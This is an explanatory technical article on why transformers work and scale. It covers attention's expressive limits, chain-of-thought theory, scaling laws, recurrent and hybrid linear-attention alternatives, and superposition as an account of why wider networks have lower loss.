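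A head can give almost all of its weight to one token. Scores of 20, 10 and 0 would give the first token a weight of more than 0.9999. Theorists often study *hard attention*, which uses only the highest-scoring position. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what such models can do. One type of hard-attention decoder can recognize exactly the patterns that a formula in first-order logic can define by referring to the tokens and their order. Each of these networks therefore has an equivalent logical formula, although somebody would still have to find and interpret it. In practice, language models use softmax, which suits gradient descent because a small change in a score makes a small change in the output.

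Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention weights might make models easier to interpret, a claim that later researchers disputed.

### Training on every position at once

A classical recurrent network, the kind that transformers replaced, reads a text one token at a time. It keeps a vector called the *hidden state* and updates it with each token:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

A recurrent network can't process the thousandth token until it has the hidden state from the 999th. A transformer has no such chain within a layer. During training the whole text is already available, so each layer can compute the queries, keys and values for all 1,000 positions together. The mask limits each position to the tokens up to that point, so one pass gives 1,000 next-token predictions. The layers still run in order, but their number doesn't depend on the length of the text. Graphics chips suit this work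 because they carry out many multiplications at the same time. A trained model loses this advantage when it writes text, because it has to produce each token before it can predict the next.

Self-attention also shortens the path between distant tokens. In a recurrent network, information from the first token must persist through 999 updates to reach the thousandth. Self-attention can move it there in one step. Vaswani and colleagues argued that short paths make long-distance connections easier to learn, because the signals that adjust the weights travel along the same paths.

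Not all recurrent networks have to be slow to train. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, explain why a *linear* recurrent network avoids the problem. Its update has the form *h*ₜ = *Aₜh*ₜ₋₁ + *bₜ*. Two such updates in a row give

*A*₂(*A*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂ = (*A*₂*A*₁)*h* + (*A*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂)

which is another update of the same form. A program can therefore merge neighboring updates in pairs, then merge the pairs, and finish 1,000 tokens in about ten rounds. A nonlinear function *f* generally doesn't allow this. Merrill and colleagues show that nonlinear networks can solve problems that probably need much longer chains of computation, and they estimate a slowdown of 16 to 20 times for texts of 64,000 to a million tokens.

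*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple, 2025) offers a partial way around this too, by training nonlinear recurrent networks in parallel. The method starts with a guess for every hidden state, measures how far the guesses are from satisfying the update formula, and corrects them all together. Each round of corrections is a linear recurrence, so it can use the merging trick. Three rounds were enough to train modified versions of two classical designs with 7 billion weights, which predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size. In the worst case, the method needs as many rounds as there are tokens, and then it has no advantage over going through them in order.

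### The cost of comparing everything

A head compares about 500,000 pairs of queries and keys for 1,000 tokens, and about two million for 2,000 tokens. The work grows with the square of the text's length, while in a recurrent network it grows in proportion to the length. This mattered little in 2017. Vaswani and colleagues noted that self-attention takes less work than a recurrent layer when the text has fewer tokens than each vector has numbers, which was usually true of single sentences but is no longer true for models that process whole books.

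Writing text also takes memory. The mask prevents new tokens from changing the keys and values of earlier ones, so the program stores these in a *key-value cache* instead of computing them again for every new token. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, has 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers, so its cache holds about 2.4 million numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the cache takes up nearly 10 gigabytes for the model's maximum text of 2,048 tokens, and would take up nearly 5 terabytes for a million tokens.

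Newer models reduce the memory needed for keys and values in several ways. Meta's Llama 3 shares keys and values among groups of heads, and DeepSeek-V3 stores them in compressed form. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses self-attention in only 12 of its 48 layers and a linear recurrent design in the other 36. The recurrent layers keep a state of fixed size, so they can't store every earlier token separately. The attention layers let the model look up earlier tokens directly.

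### What one pass can't compute

Parallel processing also limits, in theory, how many steps a transformer can carry out in sequence. Suppose a text lists 1,000 if-then rules in random order and the question is what follows from them. A forward-chaining engine can take as many rounds as it needs, but a 96-layer transformer that has to answer immediately gets only 96 rounds of attention. It could take some shortcuts, such as combining two rules into one, but no known shortcut always works when rules have several conditions.

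Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a general limit of this kind. They compared transformers with *threshold circuits*, which consist of simple gates that check whether at least, or at most, a certain number of their inputs are on. A circuit's *depth* is the longest path from an input to the output. They showed that for a transformer with *L* layers, a threshold circuit of depth

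3 + (9 + 2*c*)*L*

can compute the same output, where *c* is the depth needed to add up a list of numbers. The length of the text affects the number of gates but not the depth.

The proof relies on the numbers in a transformer being short. A calculation on a few short numbers has a limited number of possible inputs, so a shallow circuit can store the answer for each one, like a lookup table. Only the sums in attention involve the whole text, and threshold gates can add many short numbers in a fixed number of steps.

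TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits of constant depth and reasonable (polynomial) size can solve. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that ordinary algorithms can solve in polynomial time, then no transformer of this kind can solve every case of the if-then problem in one pass. Most experts believe that TC⁰ is smaller, but as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, nobody has proved it.

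The theorem assumes that the bits used to store each number grow no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything had assumed infinite precision, which no computer has. Real models use a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, which is even more restrictive for very long texts. But the limit applies only to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a large model may still handle a list of twenty rules well.

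Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They also suggest, without evidence, that these limits may help by narrowing what a network can learn.

### Why writing out the steps helps

This limit applies when the model answers without writing anything first. If it writes intermediate tokens, as in a chain of thought, each one becomes part of the input for another pass through all the layers. In the example with 1,000 rules, the model could write down each conclusion as it reaches it and use the text as working memory.

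*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler case, which amounts to tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements. Researchers widely believe that this problem lies outside TC⁰. A transformer can solve it by writing a number of tokens proportional to the number of rearrangements.

How much the extra tokens help depends on how many there are. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for an input of *n* tokens:

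- With about log *n* steps, or roughly ten for an input of 1,000 tokens, the model gains little if anything. They found no specific problem where this many would help.
- With a number of steps proportional to *n*, it can imitate any machine that has a fixed number of states and reads its input once, which includes the problem of the five objects.
- With a polynomial number of steps, such as *n*² or *n*³, it can solve exactly the problems in P.

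In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols as it moves along a tape. Each token records one step of the machine, including what it wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current location, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the location, uses attention to find the last step there, and copies the symbol written at that step. The proof uses an idealized attention that divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions, and a slightly modified way of rescaling the vectors.

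However many steps a transformer is allowed, some problems require more. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved under similar assumptions that a transformer allowed about *n*^1.01 steps can solve problems that no transformer can solve in about *n* steps. Unlike the claim about if-then rules, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them. Extra steps also take time, because the model must finish each token before it starts the next. Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps would usually be impractical.

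## How well do transformers scale, and how much of that is due to attention?

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data, or the computation that went into training it. Researchers find one by training many models, recording their losses and fitting a curve. The best-known version for language models comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to more than 400 transformers at DeepMind:

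*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because most text can continue in more than one way. *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from having too few weights, and *B*/*D*^β the extra loss from having too little text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink. All five constants come from the fit, and they change with the data and the way a program splits text into tokens.

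Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted the formula to models trained on C4, a public collection of web pages. They assumed that α and β were equal and got *E* = 1.869, *A* = 521, *B* = 1,488 and α = β = 0.353. With these values, the formula gives:

| Weights | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.349 | 0.347 | 2.565 |
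| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.273 | 0.347 | 2.489 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 0.155 | 0.347 | 2.371 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.155 | 0.154 | 2.178 |

Doubling the weights multiplies the size term by 2^−0.353, or 0.78, a cut of about 22%. Ten times the weights cuts it by a little over 55%. These percentages are the same for small and large models, which makes the curve a *power law*. Theorists trace this shape partly to how networks fit many features into a limited width. Progress also requires much larger models, because each halving of the size term takes about seven times as many weights.

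More weights can't make up for a lack of data. With 20 billion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 2.216, which is worse than the loss in the last row of the table. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives the correct next token rises from 7.7% in the first row to 11.3% in the last. The best possible figure under this fit is about 15%.

The formula is less reliable far outside the range of the models used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used fits to small training runs to predict the loss of larger ones, and found that the errors grew with the gap in computation.

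### Splitting the budget

Training a transformer takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, each weight needs roughly two operations to make the prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weight. A developer with a fixed computing budget therefore has to choose between a larger model and more data.

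In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in computation to make the model larger. With ten times the computation, they concluded, the model should be about 5.5 times as large and trained on 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in computation.

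The formula shows where the balance lies. Adding 1% more weights lowers the size term by about α percent, and removing 1% of the data raises the data term by about β percent. The best split is where the gain equals the loss:

α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β

If α and β are equal, this simplifies to *D*/*N* = (*B*/*A*)^(1/α). With the C4 values, the ratio is about 20 tokens per weight at any budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio stays nearly constant in practice because α and β are close.

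DeepMind tested the new rule with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tests than the company's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large and took about the same computation to train. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight. By the C4 values, the computation used to train it could have trained a model of about 52 billion weights on a trillion tokens, with a loss of 2.04 instead of 2.06. The improvement in loss is small, but the model would also have been less than a third of the size and would have taken much less computation to run.

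*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that later researchers traced Kaplan's error to his use of small models, the omission of token vectors from the count of weights, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to his use of training runs that had not yet converged.

The ratio of 20 is now mostly a reference point. It minimizes the loss for a given training budget, but a company also pays each time somebody uses the model, so it often makes sense to train a smaller model for longer. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast study by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, estimates that leading models are trained on up to 100 times the recommended amount of data.

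### What the loss leaves out

A scaling law predicts the average loss over all tokens, but we can infer little from that average about any particular ability. Suppose one token in 100,000 closes a Python string that contains an apostrophe. A model that learns to predict these tokens might raise their probability from 1% to 99%, but its average loss would fall by only about 0.00005, which is too little to notice on a loss curve.

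Abilities can also appear to arrive suddenly. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that this is often an effect of how researchers score them. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves the problem about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it solves the problem about 60% of the time, so steady progress on the steps looks like a jump in the final score. This explains some of the surprises after the fact, but a developer still can't use the formula to predict which tasks the next model will be able to do.

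Benchmarks measure abilities more directly, but they become less informative over time. Sebastian Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares results from early 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor Opus 4.6 scored almost the same, although users found the newer model better. Raschka thought the benchmark had probably stopped measuring progress. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next, which uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion weights for each token, scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading commercial model from a few months earlier.

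Size still seems to help. Z.ai's GLM-5 was much stronger than GLM-4.7, released two months earlier with half as many weights. Raschka thinks the larger size explains most of the gain, but Z.ai probably improved the training as well. Scaling laws for next-token prediction don't cover much of the training that follows pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that teaching models to reason at length helped about as much as using ten times the pretraining computation. Patel and Han attribute much of the progress of the last two years to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training reinforces its successful attempts.

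### The case for attention

Kaplan and colleagues also compared transformers with *LSTMs* (long short-term memory networks), the standard recurrent networks before 2017. An LSTM has learned gates that control what its hidden state keeps and discards. With the same data and the same length of text, LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of the text as well as transformers of equal size, but they did worse on later tokens. This is consistent with attention's direct access to earlier tokens being important, since later tokens have more text before them.

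Gundlach and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal amounts of computation. Their LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the gap grew with scale. When they removed four improvements made to transformers since 2017, the models needed more computation, but their losses still fell with scale at almost the same rate.

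This experiment used small models, with at most 29 million weights. The LSTM followed a design from before the transformer and had a single layer, because a second one made it worse. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for large transformers but very little time on large LSTMs, so Gundlach and colleagues accept that more tuning could narrow the gap.

The best evidence for attention from larger models comes from *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022). They trained over 100 models of ten designs, with between 15 million and 40 billion weights. The plain transformer improved fastest with scale, although other designs had a lower loss at some sizes. One of the other designs used *convolutions*, which mix information only from nearby positions. Its smallest version had a loss of 2.50, almost the same as the transformer's 2.47, but with more than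 2 billion weights its loss was 1.75, compared with 1.49 for the transformer.

Performer, which approximates attention with less computation, also did poorly. Between its medium and large versions, its loss fell from 2.23 to 2.16, while the transformer's fell from 1.75 to 1.61. This result may not apply to every design that avoids comparing all pairs of tokens, because Tay and colleagues tested no LSTMs, and the recurrent designs that now compete with transformers did not exist yet. They also trained every model for the same number of steps, so the larger ones did not get the extra data they would have received under Hoffmann's rule.

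### A recurrent network with a lower loss

The newer *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives the opposite result. It compared transformers with xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, in 672 training runs on models with 80 million to 7 billion weights, using 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. For the same computation, xLSTM had a lower loss throughout this range.

Like transformers, the xLSTM models in the study alternate feed-forward layers with layers that mix information across positions. Only the mixing layers differ, and those in xLSTM use a recurrent update that allows parallel training. Beck and colleagues used the same training procedure for both designs.

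Beck and colleagues attribute xLSTM's better result to recurrence needing less computation. The usual estimate of 6*ND* operations leaves out the computation used to compare tokens, so they counted it separately. Their texts were mostly 8,192 tokens long, and at that length a transformer uses a noticeable part of its compute budget on attention. An xLSTM can use that part for additional weights. When they plotted loss against size for the best model at each budget, both designs fell close to the same line. This suggests that xLSTM did better because it could be larger for the same amount of computation, and that its way of mixing information was about as good as attention for predicting the next token.

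Recurrence also helps the model generate text faster. After a prompt of 16,000 tokens, an xLSTM with 7 billion weights produced each new token faster than a transformer with 160 million, according to conference slides by Beck and colleagues. The tests ran on a single chip, without many of the optimizations that commercial services use.

Three of the five researchers work for NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM, and one of them, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the LSTM. An independent replication would therefore be useful, although their transformer results closely match earlier ones from another group. xLSTM's advantage may also shrink at larger scales. At about 22 tokens per weight, the transformer's loss fell slightly faster as computation increased (the exponent was 0.050, against 0.047 for xLSTM). This small difference could matter for leading models, which use far more computation than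 any run in the study.

The larger problem is that the study measured only loss and did not test whether the models could find and repeat something from earlier in a text.

### Looking things up

Instead of a key-value cache, most of the newer recurrent designs have a table of fixed size, to which they add every token's key and value. These designs are often called *linear attention*, because they drop the softmax and their cost grows in proportion to the length of the text. Without softmax, a head would multiply each value *v* by the match between its key *k* and the query *q*, and add up the results:

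*v*₁(*k*₁·*q*) + *v*₂(*k*₂·*q*) + … = (*v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ + …)*q*

The part in brackets doesn't depend on the query, so the program can keep it as a running total *S* and discard the individual keys and values.

Such a memory could store one-digit phone extensions. Ana's extension is 4 and her key is (1, 0), while Ben's is 7 and his key is (0, 1). The memory holds the total, 4 × (1, 0) + 7 × (0, 1) = (4, 7). A query with Ana's key returns 4, and one with Ben's returns 7. If Carl is added with extension 5 and key (0.6, 0.8), the total becomes (7, 11). A query for Ana then returns 7 instead of 4, because Carl's key overlaps with hers and a vector of two numbers has room for only two keys that don't overlap.

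Newer designs such as DeltaNet reduce this interference by changing the memory only by the difference between what it returns for a key and what it should return. When Carl arrives, the memory already returns 8 for his key. The program changes it just enough to return 5, which makes the total (2.2, 4.6). Carl's extension is now right, and Ana's and Ben's are still wrong, but by less than they would be without the correction. An attention head that kept all three keys could give nearly all of its weight to the right one.

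A network with a fixed-size memory can't copy arbitrarily long texts. If the memory has *b* bits, it can be in at most 2^*b* states, so if there are more than 2^*b* possible texts, at least two must leave it in the same state. The network then can't repeat both correctly. Samy Jelassi and colleagues used an argument of this kind in 2024 and proved that a two-layer transformer can copy far longer strings. Recurrent models may store millions of numbers, so in ordinary use, interference is probably a bigger problem than this limit.

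Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how much lookup ability recurrent designs lose in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*. They trained 72 models with six kinds of linear layer, either alone or mixed with full self-attention. The average score on language tests hardly changed with the share of full attention. But the share mattered more on RULER, a set of tests for finding and combining information in long texts. Models with 1.3 billion weights scored from about 0.1 to 0.35 on RULER without full attention, while a transformer of that size scored about 0.42. Most of the mixed models came close to or exceeded the transformer's score when they had one full-attention layer for every three linear ones.

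This makes xLSTM's lower loss weaker evidence that attention is unnecessary. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on exact lookup, so a model's ability to look things up barely affects its loss.

### Three to one

Results like these are why many open models now combine the two kinds of layer. Alibaba first tried three linear layers for every attention layer in Qwen3-Next, as an alternative to its ordinary transformers, and then adopted that ratio for its main line with Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear has 20 linear layers and 7 attention layers. Raschka notes that Ant Group's Ling 2.5 has only one attention layer for every seven linear ones.

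In Wang's models, a three-to-one mixture cut the memory for keys and values to a quarter while keeping nearly all the recall. But the largest model had 1.3 billion weights, and all worked with texts of at most 4,096 tokens, which is a limited basis for designing a model hundreds of times larger. Companies have published few full-size comparisons in which only the layers differ. Ant Group reports that Ling 2.5 processes long texts 3.5 times as fast as Kimi K2, but Raschka points out that the two models differ in many other ways.

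MiniMax, a Chinese company, used linear attention in most layers of MiniMax-01 and M1 in 2025, then returned to full attention in its M2 series. Its engineers said the mixed design had matched full attention on common benchmarks, but weaknesses in multi-step reasoning became clear at larger scale. They also found that the software for linear attention was less mature. M2.5, from February 2026, still uses full attention in every layer. Other companies' models, such as GLM-5, keep attention but make it *sparse*, so that each position attends to only a selection of earlier tokens.

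A layer may be too large a unit for deciding where attention is necessary. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) studied how one of the company's small models looks up facts in long texts. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output for a slightly altered text, and recorded how much the model's score for the right answer changed. Only a few heads in each layer mattered. They then kept full attention for those heads and converted the others to linear attention. With one full-attention head for every seven linear ones, the new model handled long texts about as well as a model with one full-attention layer for every three linear ones. The model had 1.7 billion weights, so it is not yet clear whether the result holds for large models.

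### Dividing the credit

Like transformers, LSTMs, convolutional networks and xLSTM improved as they grew, though at different rates. Training sets the weights of all these models from data, so a larger model doesn't require people to write more content, as a larger rule base does. However, learning doesn't guarantee improvement with size, as one of Tay's ten designs, which reused the same weights in every layer, got worse as it grew.

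Data quality also matters more than the focus on architecture suggests. Patel and Han combined training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with collections of text from the same years. Better data cut the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The models were small and all of the recipes were for transformers, so the results don't measure the effect of switching from LSTMs to transformers. Patel and Han add that saved computation is probably the wrong measure of the recipes, because their main benefit was to keep very large training runs from breaking down. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data.

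Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated that the change from LSTMs to transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352. All the improvements they considered reduced it by a factor of 3,360 together. The estimate for transformers is very sensitive to the slope of the LSTM's curve, which they measured only on tiny models. It also doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because their transformers had many layers, a residual stream and feed-forward layers, while the LSTM had one recurrent layer. The xLSTM models replaced attention but kept most of the transformer's layout, and they retained the advantage in loss.

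The effect of parallel training is harder to measure. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations, not hours, so their figures leave out the time an LSTM loses by processing tokens one after another. But Tay's convolutions, xLSTM and the recurrent networks that Danieli and colleagues trained at Apple all reached billions of weights without self-attention, and all trained in parallel, so parallel training looks more necessary for scaling than attention. Nobody has tested this directly, because training a strictly sequential network with as much computation as a leading model would take far too long.

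Exact lookup is the best-supported contribution of attention itself, and a minority of layers or heads may be enough to provide it. This ability is still important, because a model that reasons in writing has to find what it wrote earlier, and a model that edits software has to copy names exactly.

Replacing attention would not make these systems easier to explain. An xLSTM also learns its weights by gradient descent, and its memory mixes information from many tokens in the same table of numbers.

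## Why does loss fall as networks widen, and how does that make them harder to read?

The *width* of a transformer is the length of the vector it keeps for each token. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens but a width of only 12,288, and it also has to represent many other things, such as whether a string is open or whether a text is in French. Researchers call each such property a *feature* and usually assume that a network represents it as a direction in its activations, with the activations moving further in that direction the more strongly the feature is present. If there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap. Researchers call this *superposition*.

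Researchers first proposed superposition to explain why some neurons are hard to interpret. More recently, a group at MIT has argued that it also explains why wider networks have lower loss. If both explanations are right, superposition helps networks perform well but also makes them hard to read.

### How much do directions have to overlap?

The overlap of two vectors of length 1 is their product, calculated the way an attention head multiplies a query and a key. Perpendicular vectors have an overlap of 0, and identical ones have an overlap of 1. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. Three are best placed 120 degrees apart, for example at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Every pair then has an overlap of −0.5, and in any other arrangement at least one pair has an overlap of 0.5 or more, ignoring the sign.

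Higher dimensions are much roomier. Lloyd Welch proved in 1974 that if *n* vectors of length 1 share *m* dimensions, and *n* is larger than *m*, the largest overlap is at least

√((*n* − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1)))

For three vectors in a plane, this gives 0.5. For 50,000 vectors in 4,000 dimensions, it gives about 0.015, which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees. A network could therefore, in principle, have twelve times as many features as dimensions and keep them all nearly perpendicular.

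The Welch bound is a minimum that many sets of vectors can't reach, but the typical overlap between random directions is about 1/√*m*, which is close to the bound when *n* is much larger than *m*. In 4,000 dimensions the typical overlap is 0.016, although the worst of the 1.25 billion pairs would overlap by about 0.1. Because the typical overlap scales as 1/√*m*, doubling the width halves its square, which matters for the loss.

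### Why rare features can share

Overlap causes interference, like the wrong phone extensions that the small memory returned once Carl's key overlapped with Ana's. Whether sharing is still worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. When active, the first feature adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1. To read the first feature, the network turns negative numbers into zero. To read the second, it flips the sign and then does the same. Both readings are right unless both features are active. Then the 1 and the −1 cancel out, and the network reads both features as absent.

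Suppose each feature is active in 1% of inputs, independently of the other. Both are active in 0.01% of inputs, and each such input causes two errors, so the average error is 0.0002. If the network instead stored only the first feature and always treated the second as absent, the average error would be 0.01, which is fifty times as large. In general, if *p* is the probability that a feature is active, the average error is 2*p*² when the features share and *p* when one is dropped, so sharing is better whenever *p* is below one half. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses a similar comparison to show that when features are rare and independent, a network can always improve on having no overlap.

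The network has to turn negative numbers into zero to read the features accurately from the number they share. Shi and colleagues show that a linear reading, which only multiplies the shared number and adds a constant, recovers at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A researcher who tests for a feature with a linear method can therefore miss one that the network's next layer could read almost perfectly.

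The three directions in the plane work similarly. If one feature is active, the readings for the other two are negative, so they become zero. But if all three are equally active, their vectors add up to zero, and no method can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

In a large network, many small overlaps between features add up. If ten features are active at strength 1 in 4,000 dimensions, the interference with any other feature is typically about √(10/4,000), or 0.05. The network can filter this out by ignoring small values, which also weakens the real signals slightly. With 1,000 active features, the typical interference is 0.5, which is hard to distinguish from a real signal. The number of features a network can usefully store therefore depends heavily on how many are active at once.

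### Polysemantic neurons

A *neuron* is a single entry in a layer's activations. In the three-feature example, the first entry changes with every feature and the second changes with two of them, so neither has a single meaning. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is *polysemantic*. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

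Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but they can also occur without it. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each has its own neuron. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. Anyone who knew the rotation could reverse it and get back two readable neurons. In superposition, with 50,000 features in 4,000 dimensions, no rotation could give each feature its own neuron.

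Shi and colleagues describe other reasons for caution. Victor Lecomte and colleagues found in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can form even in networks with enough neurons to represent every feature, because the random starting weights assign several features to the same neuron and training sometimes leaves them there. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that the texts that most strongly activate a random direction show a coherent pattern about as often as those that most strongly activate a real neuron. Nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a trained language model comes from superposition rather than from these other causes.

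### A toy model with adjustable superposition

The main evidence that connects superposition to scaling comes from Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They adapted a small network that Anthropic researchers had introduced in 2022 to study superposition. Its input is a list of up to 10,240 features, of which one is active on average. The network compresses the list into a much shorter vector of *m* numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original:

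*h* = *W*ᵀ*x*

*y* = max(0, *Wh* + *b*)

Each row of *W* is the direction of one feature. The loss is the squared difference between the reconstruction *y* and the input *x*. The model has no attention and doesn't predict a next token, so the loss comes only from having to fit the features into *m* dimensions.

Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition with *weight decay*, a common training technique that shrinks the weights a little at every step. With ordinary weight decay, the vectors of rare features shrank to almost nothing and only the most frequent features remained. When they reversed the process and pulled each feature's vector toward length 1, nearly all the features kept a vector, and their directions overlapped.

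With weak superposition, the loss was nearly proportional to the sum of the frequencies of the features that the network had dropped. If the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^α, with α above 1, and the network keeps the *m* most common features, the loss falls as 1/*m*^(α−1). If the frequencies follow some other pattern, the loss generally doesn't follow a power law.

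With strong superposition, the loss was close to a power law whether the frequencies fell exponentially, as a power law or in a straight line. Across a wide range of distributions, it was proportional to 1/*m*. Liu and colleagues explain this by the geometry. The error that one feature causes in another is proportional to their overlap, the loss squares the errors, and the squared overlap is about 1/*m*. Only when a few features were much more common than the rest did the exponent change, to about 2(α − 1). These rules give the following reductions in loss when the width doubles:

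| α | Weak superposition | Strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |

In a controlled experiment, networks with strong superposition also had a lower loss than networks of the same width with weak superposition. Liu and colleagues observed the rule for the exponent but did not fully derive it.

Guo and colleagues later found that the 1/*m* rule holds only above a certain width. They used 10,000 equally common features, with an average of 50 active at once. In narrow networks, training still gave some features a clear direction and dropped the others, and the loss fell slowly with width. In wider networks, every feature had a direction and the loss fell as about 1/*m*. The behavior changes because dropping a feature adds the same amount to the loss at any width, while the interference from keeping it falls as the network widens. The critical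 width is roughly proportional to *E* log(*n*/*E*), where *n* is the number of features and *E* is the average number active at once.

### The test on language models

Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in open language models from four families, GPT-2, OPT, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated every token as a feature and took its direction from the token's row in the final table of weights, which produces the vocabulary scores. The average squared overlap between these rows fell roughly as 1/*m*. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent near 1, well within the range where the toy model gives a loss proportional to 1/*m*.

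They then fitted the models' losses with the formula

*L* = *C*/*m*^*a* + *R*

where *R* is the part that doesn't depend on size and can differ between model families and test texts. The exponent *a* came out at 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width would remove about 47% of the first term, close to the 50% in the toy model.

Liu and colleagues also calculated an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for DeepMind's Chinchilla models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they got it by multiplying the known exponent for the number of weights, 0.35, by 2.52, the exponent for how the number of weights grew with width in those models.

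The wider models in these families usually have more layers too, so some of the improvement that the fit assigns to width may come from depth. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, tried to separate the two with the formula

*L* = *c*₁/*t*^(1/3) + *c*₂/*m* + *c*₃/*ℓ* + *L*₀

where *t* measures training time and *ℓ* is the number of layers. They attribute the depth term to layers that do similar work and average out one another's errors. The formula fits the Pythia and Chinchilla models well, though Liu and Gore acknowledge that Pythia's range of sizes is too small to settle the width and depth terms.

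Their formula also implies a limit on how much of the loss superposition can explain. The number of weights grows with the square of the width but only in proportion to the depth, so when a model of a given size has the best width and depth, the width term is twice the depth term. With the best split between model size and training, the terms for training, width and depth have a ratio of 3:2:1. The width term is then a third of the total, so even if Liu and Gore are right, superposition would account for only a third of the loss that scaling can remove.

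### Other explanations of the power law

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed that how fast loss falls as networks grow depends on the dimension of the data. Photographs of a teapot on a turntable may each contain thousands of pixels, but only the teapot's angle changes, so they lie along a curve in the space of possible images. Mathematicians call such a curve, or its equivalent in more dimensions, a *manifold*. In this account, a larger network divides the manifold into smaller pieces and approximates the right answer on each. Halving the width of the pieces takes twice as many pieces on a curve but 1,024 times as many on a ten-dimensional manifold, so loss falls more slowly when the data has more dimensions.

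Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that networks learn separate skills, starting with those most often useful. If the usefulness of skills follows a power law, so does the loss from the skills the network hasn't learned. Liu and colleagues point out that this gives the same result as their toy model with weak superposition, with skills in place of features.

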